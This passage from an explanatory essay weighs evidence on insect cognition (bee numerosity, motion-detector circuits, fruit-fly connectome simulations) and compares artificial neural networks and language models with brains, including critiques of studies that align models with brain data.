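In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) tested this objection with the same set of images. They trained 20 honeybees, half to choose more shapes and half to choose fewer, and the bees then got 71.3% of choices right with shapes they hadn't trained on. The researchers next showed them cards with two shapes each, some visually busier than others. A bee choosing by number should have had no preference. But in about two-thirds of their choices, the bees trained on "more" took the busier cards and the bees trained on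 "fewer" took the plainer ones. When the choice was between two busy shapes and three plain ones, only 36.7% of the bees' choices matched the number rule they had been trained on. The researchers also built a model of nine artificial neurons that responded only to how often light and dark alternated. It reproduced the earlier results, including the one with the blank card.

In 2026 Mirko Zanon, Howard and colleagues replied that a bee's eyesight is too coarse to see much of the detail measured in this analysis. They measured the cards again at a honeybee's resolution and found that cards with more shapes no longer reliably had more visible detail, according to ScienceAlert's *Bees Actually Can Count, New Study Suggests*. They concluded that the bees "were engaging in abstract numerical reasoning", as quoted in Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math*.

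The reply is a serious problem for the nine-neuron model, which used only that detail. It seems less able to explain why the bees in the 2021 experiment chose by appearance rather than number when the two conflicted. Repeating that test with cards matched at the bees' own visual resolution would probably be the best way to settle this.

Other experiments give some support to the idea that bees respond to number. *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*, a 2013 review, describes bees that looked at a sample card and then had to choose the card with the same number of objects. They matched blue dots to yellow lemons about 80% of the time, and did just as well when experimenters controlled for total edge length and area. But when the choice was between three and four dots, they could match three to three but did no better than chance at matching four to four.

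### Counting with four neurons

Even if bees do respond to number, they may need only a simple mechanism to do so. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, found that bumblebees inspect the items in a pattern one after another. A bee scans a pattern from only a centimetre or two away, so she sees a small patch of it at a time.

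Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, simulated how a bee could estimate number from this changing view. Each of their four artificial neurons has a simple job:

1. The brightness neuron responds whenever the view gets lighter or darker, as it does when the bee crosses the edge of an item.
2. One memory neuron gets a strong signal from the brightness neuron, so a single change brings it close to its maximum. It records that something has changed recently.
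3. The other memory neuron gets only a weak signal, so each change adds a little to its activity. It keeps a rough running total.
4. The evaluation neuron takes the running total away from the activity of the first memory neuron. The more items the bee has passed, the lower its activity.

To choose two items over four, the simulated bee scans a pattern and leaves if the evaluation neuron's output falls below about 0.8. Otherwise, it lands when the scan ends. To choose the larger number, it reverses the rule. It never compares two patterns or forms a number such as "three".

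When Vasas and Chittka gave the model the view from a real bee's recorded flight, it correctly predicted which patterns the bee would reject and where she would land. It also matched the choices of Howard's bees and treated the blank card as the smallest number. It did better than the bees, which had failed to choose zero over two. But nobody had recorded those bees' flights, so for this comparison the researchers had to assume that each bee flew over every item exactly once. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* (Rapp, Nawrot and Stern, 2020) points out that Vasas and Chittka also set the model's connections by hand, which leaves open how a bee would learn them.

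The model shows only that a bee could estimate number this way. Vasas and Chittka think a real circuit would probably need more than four neurons. They also made predictions that could prove the model wrong. Because the running total fades, a bee that is delayed during a scan should underestimate the number of items. And because the circuit only classifies a total as high or low, a bee should be unable to learn to pick the middle one of three numbers.

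Experimenters also trained bees to tell whether one shape was above or below a reference shape, which seems to require an idea of spatial relations. Film of their flights suggested that the bees could have used an even simpler method, inspecting only the bottom of each picture. If the reference shape was there, the other shape had to be above it.

### Rolling balls and opening boxes

In most counting experiments, bees choose between pictures. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London instead had bumblebees move a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water. Bees learned this best by watching another bee, who always moved the farthest of three balls because the other two had been glued down during her training. The observers' balls were all loose, and they mostly moved the nearest one, so they had learned something about the result and not simply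 copied her movements.

More recently, Garcia de Jesús (2026), in *Bumblebees can solve problems on their own*, reports that untrained bumblebees used a ball like a ladder to get sugar from a flower they couldn't otherwise reach. Daniel (2026), in *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps*, compares this with problem-solving by animals with much larger brains. The comparison with chimpanzees holds only if the bees used the ball to get to the flower, and didn't just happen to climb it.

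In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) used a harder task, a box with two tabs. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before she could push a red tab to uncover sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, but no bee opened a box. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab, and training took about two days for each bee.

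Bridges and colleagues then paired trained bees with 15 observers that had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab. After 30 to 40 sessions together, five of the observers could open the box on their own. The researchers say this is the first evidence that any non-human animal can learn from another a behaviour too complex for it to discover alone. They admit that one bee in a million might work it out.

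The five observers that learned to open the box all had demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. Other demonstrators pushed the blue tab, moved away and came back to push the red one, and none of the five bees paired with them learned. An observer following closely behind a squeezing demonstrator would have made much the same movement and then found sugar, so she could have learned to associate the movement with the sugar without understanding why the blue tab mattered. This explanation fits the results, but the groups were small, and five other bees with squeezing demonstrators failed to learn.

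### What a simple mechanism can and cannot rule out

Finding a simple mechanism does not always show that an animal lacks an ability, because the mechanism may still track what the ability requires. Clever Hans's method was flawed because it followed the questioner and not the sum, and the nine-neuron model has a similar flaw because it follows how busy a picture looks. The four-neuron circuit does roughly follow the number of items, as long as the bee scans them one at a time.

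Vasas and Chittka write that their network works "without requiring any form of concept". That seems right, because the circuit would presumably count a striped square as several items. A child who can count understands far more than this. But the reason to think the circuit lacks concepts is the mistake it would make, not how few neurons it has. Morgan's canon is a reason not to credit the bee with concepts here, but we can't use it to work out how complicated a mechanism has to be before it can understand anything.

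People make both mistakes about language models. Some infer understanding from a correct answer, as if a bee that chose the blank card must have grasped zero. Others rule out understanding because a model only does a great many simple calculations. Alona Fyshe, a computer scientist, discusses the second idea in *What wasps can teach us about artificial intelligence* (2026), an essay for the Canadian AI institute Amii. She describes wasps that build a complicated nest by following simple rules, with none of them in charge, and compares them to the units of a neural network. But she notes that a human brain is also made of simple parts, so she looks to intent for the difference, and she thinks a wasp driven by instinct lacks it.

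Her wasps live in colonies and build nests together, so the evidence about solitary digger wasps doesn't directly apply to them. Still, wasp 91 changed her grip after six failures and got the caterpillar into the burrow. If intent means changing one's methods to reach the same result, as an AI agent does when it tries a second fix for a broken program, wasp 91 showed some sign of it. Nobody can tell from her new grip whether she consciously wanted the result.

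## What a fly's brain does without language

Researchers who study wasps and bees mostly have to infer the mechanism from the behaviour, but those who study flies can examine it much more directly. They can identify the cells that respond to movement, switch them off and see what the fly stops doing. They have also mapped the neurons in one fly's whole brain. If behaviour or wiring were enough to show what an animal represents, flies should be one of the easiest cases.

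### Steering, dodging and chasing

The history *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology* describes how flies land upside down on ceilings and patrol the air below lampshades. Flies also hold a course. If a gust turns a housefly left, everything it sees slides right, and it turns right until the sliding stops. Biologists call this the optomotor response. The review *From Photons to Behaviors* reports that studies of it led researchers to ask how insects compute movement.

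Houseflies are also very hard to swat. *Synaptic high-frequency jumping synchronises vision to high-speed behaviour* (Mansour, Takalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flies react to what they see within about 13 to 20 milliseconds, before the response of the light-sensitive cells in their eyes has peaked. A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on.

Male flies chase other flies, often in search of a mate. Varennes, Krapp and Viollet (2020), in *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly*, studied male blowflies, relatives of the housefly, as they chased a moving dummy. A simple steering rule described the flights well. The further the target was from a set position in the fly's view, the harder the fly turned. That position was straight ahead horizontally and at an angle of 23 degrees vertically. Michael Land and Thomas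 Collett had found a similar rule for horizontal turns in the lesser housefly in 1974. A car's cruise control works in much the same way, correcting more strongly the further the car is from its set speed, and it does this without any concept of a road.

A fly needs no words for any of this, and it may not need much of a picture of the world either. David Marr, a pioneer of the computational study of vision, argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that a fly probably has no conception of a surface. He thought it had only a few triggers and some quantities measured from its own position.

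### Telling left from right with two eye units

To correct its course, a fly has to detect which way the scene is moving. A single light-sensitive cell can't detect the direction, because it responds the same way whether a spot of light arrives from the left or the right. So the fly's brain has to compare signals from neighbouring parts of the eye over time.

The best-known account of how insects compute the direction of visual motion came from experiments on beetles. *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* (Borst, Haag and Mauss, 2019) traces it to Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt, who had beetles walk on a globe of Y-shaped junctions and measured their tendency to turn left or right. In 1956 they proposed a circuit that would explain the turns, and researchers then spent decades testing it on houseflies and other flies.

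Take two neighbouring eye units, A on the left and B on the right. A(t) is the signal from A at time t, and d is a short delay. The output of the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector is:

R(t) = A(t−d)B(t) − A(t)B(t−d)

The first product multiplies A's signal from a moment ago by B's signal now. The second does the same with A and B swapped.

Suppose that d is 50 milliseconds and that a bright spot takes 50 milliseconds to pass from one unit to the other. Each unit's signal is 1 when the spot is in front of it and 0 otherwise. When the spot reaches the second unit, the values are:

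| Stimulus | A(t−d) | B(t) | A(t) | B(t−d) | R(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot moving right, from A to B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spot moving left, from B to A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Steady light on both units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sign of the output gives the direction, and the subtraction cancels steady light. With an exact delay, a brief spot that took 80 milliseconds to cross would produce no output. In the usual version of the model, the delay comes from a filter that spreads the signal over time, so the detector responds to a range of speeds.

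### How stripes mislead the detector about speed

The detector is good at direction but poor at speed, and moving stripes show why. If the brightness of the stripes varies smoothly, as a sine wave, the formula simplifies to:

R = sin(2πs/w) × sin(2πfd)

Here s is the angle between the two units, w is the width of one light stripe plus one dark stripe, and f is the number of these pairs that pass each second. Speed enters the formula only through f, which is the speed divided by w. With the same delay of 50 milliseconds, the output as a share of its maximum for each pattern would be:

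| Speed of the pattern | Pairs 20° wide | Pairs 40° wide |
|---|---|---|
| 50° per second | 71% | 38% |
| 100° per second | 100% | 71% |
| 150° per second | 71% | 92% |
| 200° per second | 0% | 100% |

The narrower stripes produce the same output at 50 degrees per second as at 150. As they speed up from 100 to 200, the output falls to zero. A smearing filter makes this fall more gradual, but the output still rises to a peak and then drops. The output also depends on contrast. If both signals double, each product quadruples, so a bolder pattern looks like a change in speed. And if the width of a pair of stripes is between one and two times the angle between the units, the first factor turns negative and the detector signals the wrong direction.

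In real flies, the speed that most excites the large motion-sensitive cells depends on the width of the stripes, while the best number of stripe pairs per second stays the same, according to recordings described in *Neuronal representation of visual motion and orientation in the fly medulla*. *Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips* (2026) reports the same pattern in the turning of thrips, which are much smaller than houseflies. The thrips turned most strongly at about 150 degrees per second when the pairs were 45 degrees wide and at about 296 when they were 90 degrees wide, which is roughly 3.5 pairs per second in both cases.

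A fly's motion detectors respond to contrast as well as movement, which researchers have often treated as a defect. Egelhaaf, Kern and Lindemann (2014), in *Motion as a source of environmental information*, agree that the detectors "do not operate like speedometers" but argue that the fly may not need a speedometer. Flies turn in quick jerks, most lasting less than a tenth of a second, and fly nearly straight more than 80% of the time. During straight flight, nearby objects sweep across the eye faster than distant ones, so a detector that responds to both movement and contrast picks out the edges of nearby objects and, on this view, gives the fly a fairly good guide to what it might hit. A later review, *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects*, adds that flies and bees seem to adjust their flying speed so that the detectors stay in the range where faster motion produces a stronger response.

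It took researchers more than half a century to identify the cells that do this in fruit flies, two kinds of small neuron called T4 and T5. T4 cells respond to moving edges that get brighter, and T5 cells to edges that get darker. Each kind has four types, each responding to a different direction. When researchers blocked both kinds, the flies stopped turning with a moving scene. The 1956 model was right in outline but not in every detail. T4 and T5 cells also suppress signals from motion in the wrong direction, as a rival model had proposed for rabbits, and the subtraction happens one stage later, with the help of other cells.

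### A map of a fruit fly's brain

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the complete wiring map, or connectome, of the brain of one adult female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. An online collaboration called FlyWire produced the map from electron microscope images. Software traced the neurons through the images, and researchers and volunteers corrected its mistakes.

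The map contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The software detected about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, so fewer than half appear in the map as links between two traced neurons. The earlier connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has only about 300 neurons. Where the new map overlaps with a partial map of another fruit fly, the strong connections mostly match, which suggests that one fly's wiring is a reasonable guide to another's. In October 2025, another map, described in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, covered a male's entire central nervous system, including the nerve cord that serves the legs and wings.

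A connectome records which neurons touch which, and at how many points. It doesn't record how strongly each synapse acts or which chemicals are circulating in the brain. It also can't record movement. Mansour's group found that the light-sensitive cells in a housefly's eye twitch when light hits them, which shifts the part of the scene each cell sees.

### Predicting which neurons make a fly feed

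Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much the wiring can explain without this information. They used the FlyWire map to simulate 127,400 neurons, all following the same rule. Each neuron's voltage drifts back to a resting level. A pulse from another neuron raises or lowers it, depending on the chemical that the other neuron probably releases, and the change is larger if more synapses connect the two. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own pulse and resets. Shiu and colleagues took most of the settings from earlier research and left only one free, the size of a single synapse's effect on the voltage. They didn't train the simulation to do anything.

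A hungry fruit fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-tasting neurons, in every run the activity spread to a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it did so in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They then activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in the simulation and in living flies with genes that let light switch on the chosen type. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types predicted to have no effect also did. Guessing that none of the 106 would do anything would have been right for 92 of them, so the 10 successes out of 11 are better evidence than the overall accuracy of 95%. Across the whole study, 91% of the 164 predictions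 that the researchers tested agreed with their experiments, or 84% without these 106.

Some of the simulation's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons draws flies to weak salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding on weak sugar water but not completely prevent feeding on strong sugar water, and living flies behaved that way. Another group of neurons, in the antennae, connects directly to a cell that triggers grooming, but the simulation predicted that they would not activate it much, and recordings confirmed this. Someone who followed only the direct connections on the map would probably have got this wrong.

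Most of the failures have identifiable causes. Simulated neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibitory neurons often have nothing to inhibit, and the simulation missed the effects of neurons that work by releasing others from inhibition. The simulation also leaves out slow chemical messengers and internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because biologists already knew a lot about their inputs and outputs, so the success rate may be lower for other behaviour.

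### A worm's brain in a fly's body

This simulation could predict that a motor neuron would fire, but it had no body, so it couldn't walk. In 2026 Eon Systems, a company where one member of Shiu's team now works, attracted attention with a simulated fly that it presented as a brain "upload". Bingni Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington responded by building a model they knew was absurd. The journal eLife published their paper about it, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), in August, unrevised and with three reviewers' reports.

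Brunton and colleagues gave a simulated fly the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. Signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body, such as the angles of its joints, went through random connections to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs. The researchers left the worm's wiring fixed and trained only this network, rewarding it for matching the leg movements of real walking flies.

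The simulated fly walked realistically, with natural joint angles and well-coordinated legs. A worm has no legs, moves by wriggling, and has fewer motor neurons than a fly uses for its legs alone. Brunton and colleagues conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity".

A lifelike walk is evidence that a simulated brain is right only if a wrong brain would have produced a worse one. Here a worm's brain produced a good walk in a fly's body, because the trained network had learned to turn the brain's signals into walking. A company that shows a lifelike fly therefore has to show that the fly's own wiring contributes something. One way to test this is to shuffle the connections, and Shiu's feeding simulation passed that test. The worm result is much less of a problem for Shiu's study, which had no trained network to make up for bad wiring and made testable predictions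 about particular neurons.

The reviewers accepted the main point, but they had reservations:

- Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, but they didn't try one. A reviewer asked for this test and for one with the worm's connections shuffled.
- Worms wriggle rhythmically and flies step rhythmically. The worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm, in which case the model isn't as meaningless as Brunton and colleagues claim.
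- The trick may work only for rhythmic behaviour. Finding the way by sight, for instance, could be much harder to get out of a worm's connectome.
- Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was wrong. They don't explain how anyone could have found this out from the trained model itself, if it had contained a fly's brain and looked sensible.

The missing tests leave it unclear what the worm's wiring contributed. Even if it supplied the rhythm, nobody could infer from the walk that the simulation contained a fly's brain. This last reservation seems the most important, because people who build such models in earnest will face the same problem.

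### Learning word relations with a smell circuit

*Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?* (Liang, Ryali and colleagues, 2021) applies the design of the mushroom body to a language task. The mushroom body is the part of the brain where a fruit fly learns which smells go with food or danger. Signals about smells, and some about sights, temperature and humidity, reach about 2,000 neurons there called Kenyon cells. One large neuron then inhibits them all so strongly that only the most active few keep firing. Similar smells leave similar sets of cells active, so a fly can treat a new smell like a familiar one that resembles it.

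Liang and colleagues kept the layer of cells and the competition between them, but replaced the smells with words from a 20,000-word vocabulary. Their network had 400 simulated cells, far fewer than its inputs, whereas a fly has more Kenyon cells than input neurons. The network also learned its input connections from a collection of about six billion words and word pieces, while the fly's may be largely random.

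During training, the program went through the text in short stretches, typically of 11 words. For each stretch, it found the cell that responded most strongly and adjusted that cell's connections to fit the stretch better, giving rare words more weight. After training, a word's code was the list of cells it activated most. Words that appear in similar contexts got similar codes. When "bank" appeared in a phrase about a river, the words with the closest codes included "lake" and "creek". In a phrase about a bank account, they included "loans" and "cash".

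Its scores were respectable but not outstanding. On six sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, it agreed with the ratings less well than two older methods, GloVe and word2vec, although it almost equalled GloVe on one set. On a test of whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, it was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for GloVe, 61.2% for BERT and about 50% for guessing. Its main advantage was that it could be trained in a couple of hours, while the large version of BERT had needed four days on 64 specialized chips.

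Discover Magazine's *Fruit Fly Brain Hacked For Language Processing* overstated the network's scores by reporting that it matched the performance of artificial networks. The headline is also misleading, because the study used neither a fly nor a complete model of a fly's brain. Liang and colleagues call the study a toy example and write that the circuit did not evolve to "understand" language.

The model learned the relations between words from text, through connections that no fly has. Its way of sorting inputs into overlapping groups came from the fly's brain, and its training method would be the same as a standard clustering technique if all words were equally common. A real fly would also need some way to tell written or spoken words apart before its Kenyon cells could sort them. Even then, like the octopus on the cable, it would have learned only which words go together.

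### Finding out what the cells represent

The same circuit design can sort smells in a fly and words in a computer, so what a circuit's cells represent depends on what makes them active and what their activity does, as well as on the layout. For example, Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Domingo Sánchez drew the T4 and T5 cells in 1915, but Borst and colleagues write that researchers long had to guess what most cells in this part of the brain did, even with an almost complete catalogue of them. From 2013 onwards, researchers established the role of T4 and T5 by recording from the cells while patterns moved in front of the fly and by blocking them to see which responses disappeared. Interpretability researchers do much the same with patterns inside a language model.

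Recordings have also shown that Marr underestimated flies. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from a ring-shaped group of neurons in fruit flies walking on a ball. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and it moved around the ring as the fly turned, even in the dark. A fruit fly therefore keeps an internal record of which way it is facing, without any language. Watching the fly walk would not have revealed this record, since Brunton's simulated fly walked just as convincingly with a worm's connectome. A wiring map shows the ring and might have suggested a compass, but it took recordings from a turning fly to confirm that the active patch represents the fly's heading.

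## Artificial neural networks and the human brain

The neurons in Shiu's simulated fly send a pulse when their input reaches a threshold. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described networks of still simpler units. The networks inside language models descend from theirs. This history is one reason people compare language models with brains, but it doesn't show how much a modern network has in common with a brain.

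McCulloch and Pitts's unit is either on or off. It switches on when the number of excitatory inputs that are on reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory input is on. With two excitatory inputs, the unit computes "and" if its threshold is two and "or" if its threshold is one. An inhibitory input lets it compute "not". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of these units could evaluate any expression built from "and", "or" and "not", and they thought the brain's all-or-nothing pulses could work in the same way. A person had to choose the connections in these networks, but in 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that used examples to adjust the strength of its connections.

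A unit in a modern network takes in numbers (x), multiplies each by a weight (w), adds the results and a constant (b), and puts the total through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights and constants are the network's parameters. One common choice for f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 4, the total is 1 − 3 + 4, so the output is 2. If the constant were 1, the total would be −1 and the output would be 0.

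### What one nerve cell does

A nerve cell also combines many inputs into one output, but it does so in a much more complicated way.

| | Unit in an artificial network | Nerve cell in the human cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A number | Brief pulses, or spikes, whose rate and timing can both matter |
| Combining inputs | One weighted sum | Branches that respond to local groups of inputs before the cell combines the results |
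| Effect on other cells | Can raise the activity of some and lower that of others | Usually excites all the cells it contacts or inhibits them all |
| Chemistry | None | Substances such as dopamine change how whole groups of cells respond |

The branches, called dendrites, probably make the biggest difference to what a single cell can compute. A large cell in the cortex has thousands of synapses on its dendrites. When several neighbouring synapses on one branch are active at about the same time, molecules called NMDA receptors can let in a surge of current larger than the sum of their separate effects. Whether a given number of inputs makes the cell fire may therefore depend on where they arrive.

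In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem measured how complex an artificial neural network must be to imitate a single biological neuron. They trained networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex would fire in response to its inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one layer between the input and output was enough.

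This is a good reason not to treat an artificial unit as equivalent to a nerve cell, or a parameter as equivalent to a synapse. It doesn't show that a brain can compute anything an artificial network can't. Developers can make up for simple units by using more of them, as Beniaguev and colleagues did. The number of layers also depends on the type of network used to imitate the neuron, and that neuron was itself a simulation, which may have left out some of what a living cell does.

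### How networks learn, and why brains probably learn differently

A large model has billions of parameters to adjust during training, and testing the effect of changing each one separately would take far too long. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, calculates how to adjust all of them in one backward pass through the network.

A network with just two weights in a row shows how this works. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3. The signal becomes 2 after the first weight and 6 after the second. If the right answer was 5, the output is 1 too high. Taking half the square of this difference as the error, calculus gives the effect of each weight on it:

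- Second weight: the difference times the signal that reached this weight, or 1 × 2 = 2.
- First weight: the difference times the second weight times the input, or 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.

The program then subtracts a small fraction of these values, say a hundredth, from the weights. The weights become 1.97 and 2.98, and the output falls from 6 to about 5.87.

The calculation for the first weight uses the value of the second. In a brain, a synapse early in a chain would have to receive information about the strength of later synapses on other cells. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, and nobody has found a return path with matching strengths. Backpropagation also has to keep a record of the forward signals while it works out the corrections, whereas a brain keeps receiving new ones. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, raised objections of this kind in 1989. The synaptic changes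 biologists have observed depend largely on nearby activity. For example, a synapse often gets stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after.

The brain might still do something that has a similar effect to backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent a network's error signals back through fixed random connections instead of ones that matched the forward connections. The network learned anyway, because its forward weights gradually aligned with the random ones. Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2020 that feedback connections in the cortex could carry approximate error signals, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation as computers do, and they disagree about whether it uses an approximation.

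Children also learn from far less language than language models do. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) estimate that a child hears no more than about ten million tokens a year, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. A ten-year-old would have heard at most 100 million, so GPT-3 had at least 3,000 times as much. Most three-year-olds know fewer than a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of their language. Kodner and colleagues were replying to the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language, which holds that much of our capacity for it is innate. They answer that we can learn about as much about human language from language models as we can about how birds fly from aeroplanes.

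The comparison with aeroplanes is a fair objection to using a language model as a theory of how children learn. It is less useful for denying that language models understand anything, because aeroplanes fly.

### Predicting brain activity from a language model

A brain and a model might learn differently and still end up processing sentences in similar ways. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested this with 43 language models and three existing sets of brain recordings:

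- Ten people read short passages, one sentence at a time, in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen.
- Five people read 52 separate sentences, one word at a time, with electrodes on the surface of their brains.
- Five people listened to eight stories of about five minutes each in a scanner.

The researchers gave each model the same text and recorded its internal activity. Using part of the data, they looked for the weighted sum of the model's units that best matched the response at each point in the brain's language areas. They then used this sum to predict the response to text they had left out. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, divided by a "ceiling", an estimate of the best correlation any predictor could reach with such noisy recordings.

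The best model overall was GPT-2 XL, a predecessor of GPT-3. It scored close to 100% for the passages and the separate sentences, and 32% for the stories. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the ceilings were low. The ceiling for the passages was a correlation of 0.32, so a perfect score meant predicting only about a tenth of the raw variation in the recordings. Since the score is a ratio of correlations, 32% for the stories means the model explained roughly a tenth of the variation that could be explained.

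Schrimpf and colleagues also found that models that were better at predicting the next word tended to be better at predicting brain activity. They took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction. Even untrained models, with random parameters, predicted brain activity well above chance. They thought this showed that the way a model's layers are arranged makes it somewhat like a brain before any training.

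### How much sentence length and position explain

Later researchers found a problem in how the study split its data. Brain recordings change slowly, so two sentences from the same passage tend to get similar responses whatever they are about. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned samples to the fitting and test sets at random, which often separated neighbouring sentences. A public review of the criticism, in *Open reviews* (2025), agrees that this kind of split lets information about the test samples leak into the fitting.

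Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, showed how much the leak mattered. They built a predictor that contained no information about the words, only about which samples came from the same passage, sentence or story and how close together they were. With random assignment, it did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three sets of recordings. When they kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the fitting, the predictor's score dropped to zero. GPT-2 XL's score fell too, but not to zero. The link between how well models predicted words and how well they predicted brain recordings also disappeared, unless the comparison included the simplest models, which represent a word the same way in every context.

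In an earlier paper, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, had asked what was left to explain in the passage recordings once this problem was fixed. They started with the simplest features of a sentence and added more complicated ones:

| Predictor | Variation in the recordings predicted |
|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 2.2% |
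| The same, plus a fixed list of numbers for each word | 3.2% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 3.5% |
| All of these plus GPT-2 XL | 3.8% |
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.4% |

So a predictor based on a sentence's length, its position and roughly which words it contains does nearly as well as GPT-2 XL. Length and position alone accounted for almost everything the untrained model had predicted. This makes sense because an untrained network already has a different signal for each position, and summing its activity over a sentence gives a larger total when there are more words. The untrained model's success was therefore not evidence that the arrangement of its layers is brain-like.

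The critics don't claim that the whole field has made these mistakes. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other recordings and found that only one had assigned its samples at random. They add that studies with larger samples and longer stories often do find that models that are better at predicting words are also better at predicting brain activity. Controlling for word position may also remove activity related to meaning. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises over the course of a sentence as its meaning builds up, and a predictor based only on each word's position is credited with explaining that rise.

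Other evidence also suggests that the match is not just a product of the methods used. According to *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, GPT-2's confidence in its prediction before a word and its prediction error afterwards both help to model brain activity, and its context-dependent representations of words predict brain activity better than fixed ones do. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations persist under new measures of similarity and appear only in models trained on human language.

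Interpreting the match is harder. If the brain worked like a next-word predictor, the model's last layers should fit it best, since they are the best at predicting words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* reports that the middle layers usually fit better. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found the match in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but neither the probability the models assigned to each word nor how much they compressed the text explained which layers fitted best.

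A weighted sum fitted to the data can pick up any information that the model and the brain both carry. Two systems that take in the same sentence will both carry much information about its words and topic, however they process it. The trained network that turned a worm's brain signals into a fly's walk is an extreme example of what fitting can do. These studies therefore support the claim that models and brains represent some of the same things about a sentence. An argument that the model understands because it works like a brain also needs evidence of a shared mechanism.

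### Language and thought in the brain

The recordings came from a set of areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that researchers call the language network. Evelina Fedorenko of MIT, one of Schrimpf's co-authors, has spent much of her career studying what else these areas do. Their exact position varies from person to person, so she first locates them in each volunteer by comparing responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words. In 2011 she, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher reported that areas located this way responded strongly to sentences, but hardly at all when the same people did arithmetic, held information in memory or listened to music.

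Brain damage can sometimes show whether an area is needed for a task, which a scan can't do. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere and severe aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke. The men had great trouble with sentences whose meaning depends on word order, such as "The man chases the lion." They could still add, subtract, multiply and divide. They got subtractions right even though the order of the numbers matters, and they could work out sums with brackets. In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal had reported that a man with severe aphasia could reason about causes and about what other people believed.

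Writers on AI use these findings in two ways. The first is to argue that a system can be good at language without being good at thinking, as Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues did in a 2024 paper on language models. They distinguished knowing the rules and patterns of a language from being able to use it in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts and a sense of what other people mean. They judged that language models had largely mastered the rules and patterns but were much less reliable at the rest. If different parts of the brain supply these abilities, we shouldn't assume that a system with one of them has the others.

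The second use starts from thought without language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people don't need it to think. The kea that judged probabilities without words fit this view. Some critics of language models conclude from it that no amount of training on language could produce thought, because thought is not made of language.

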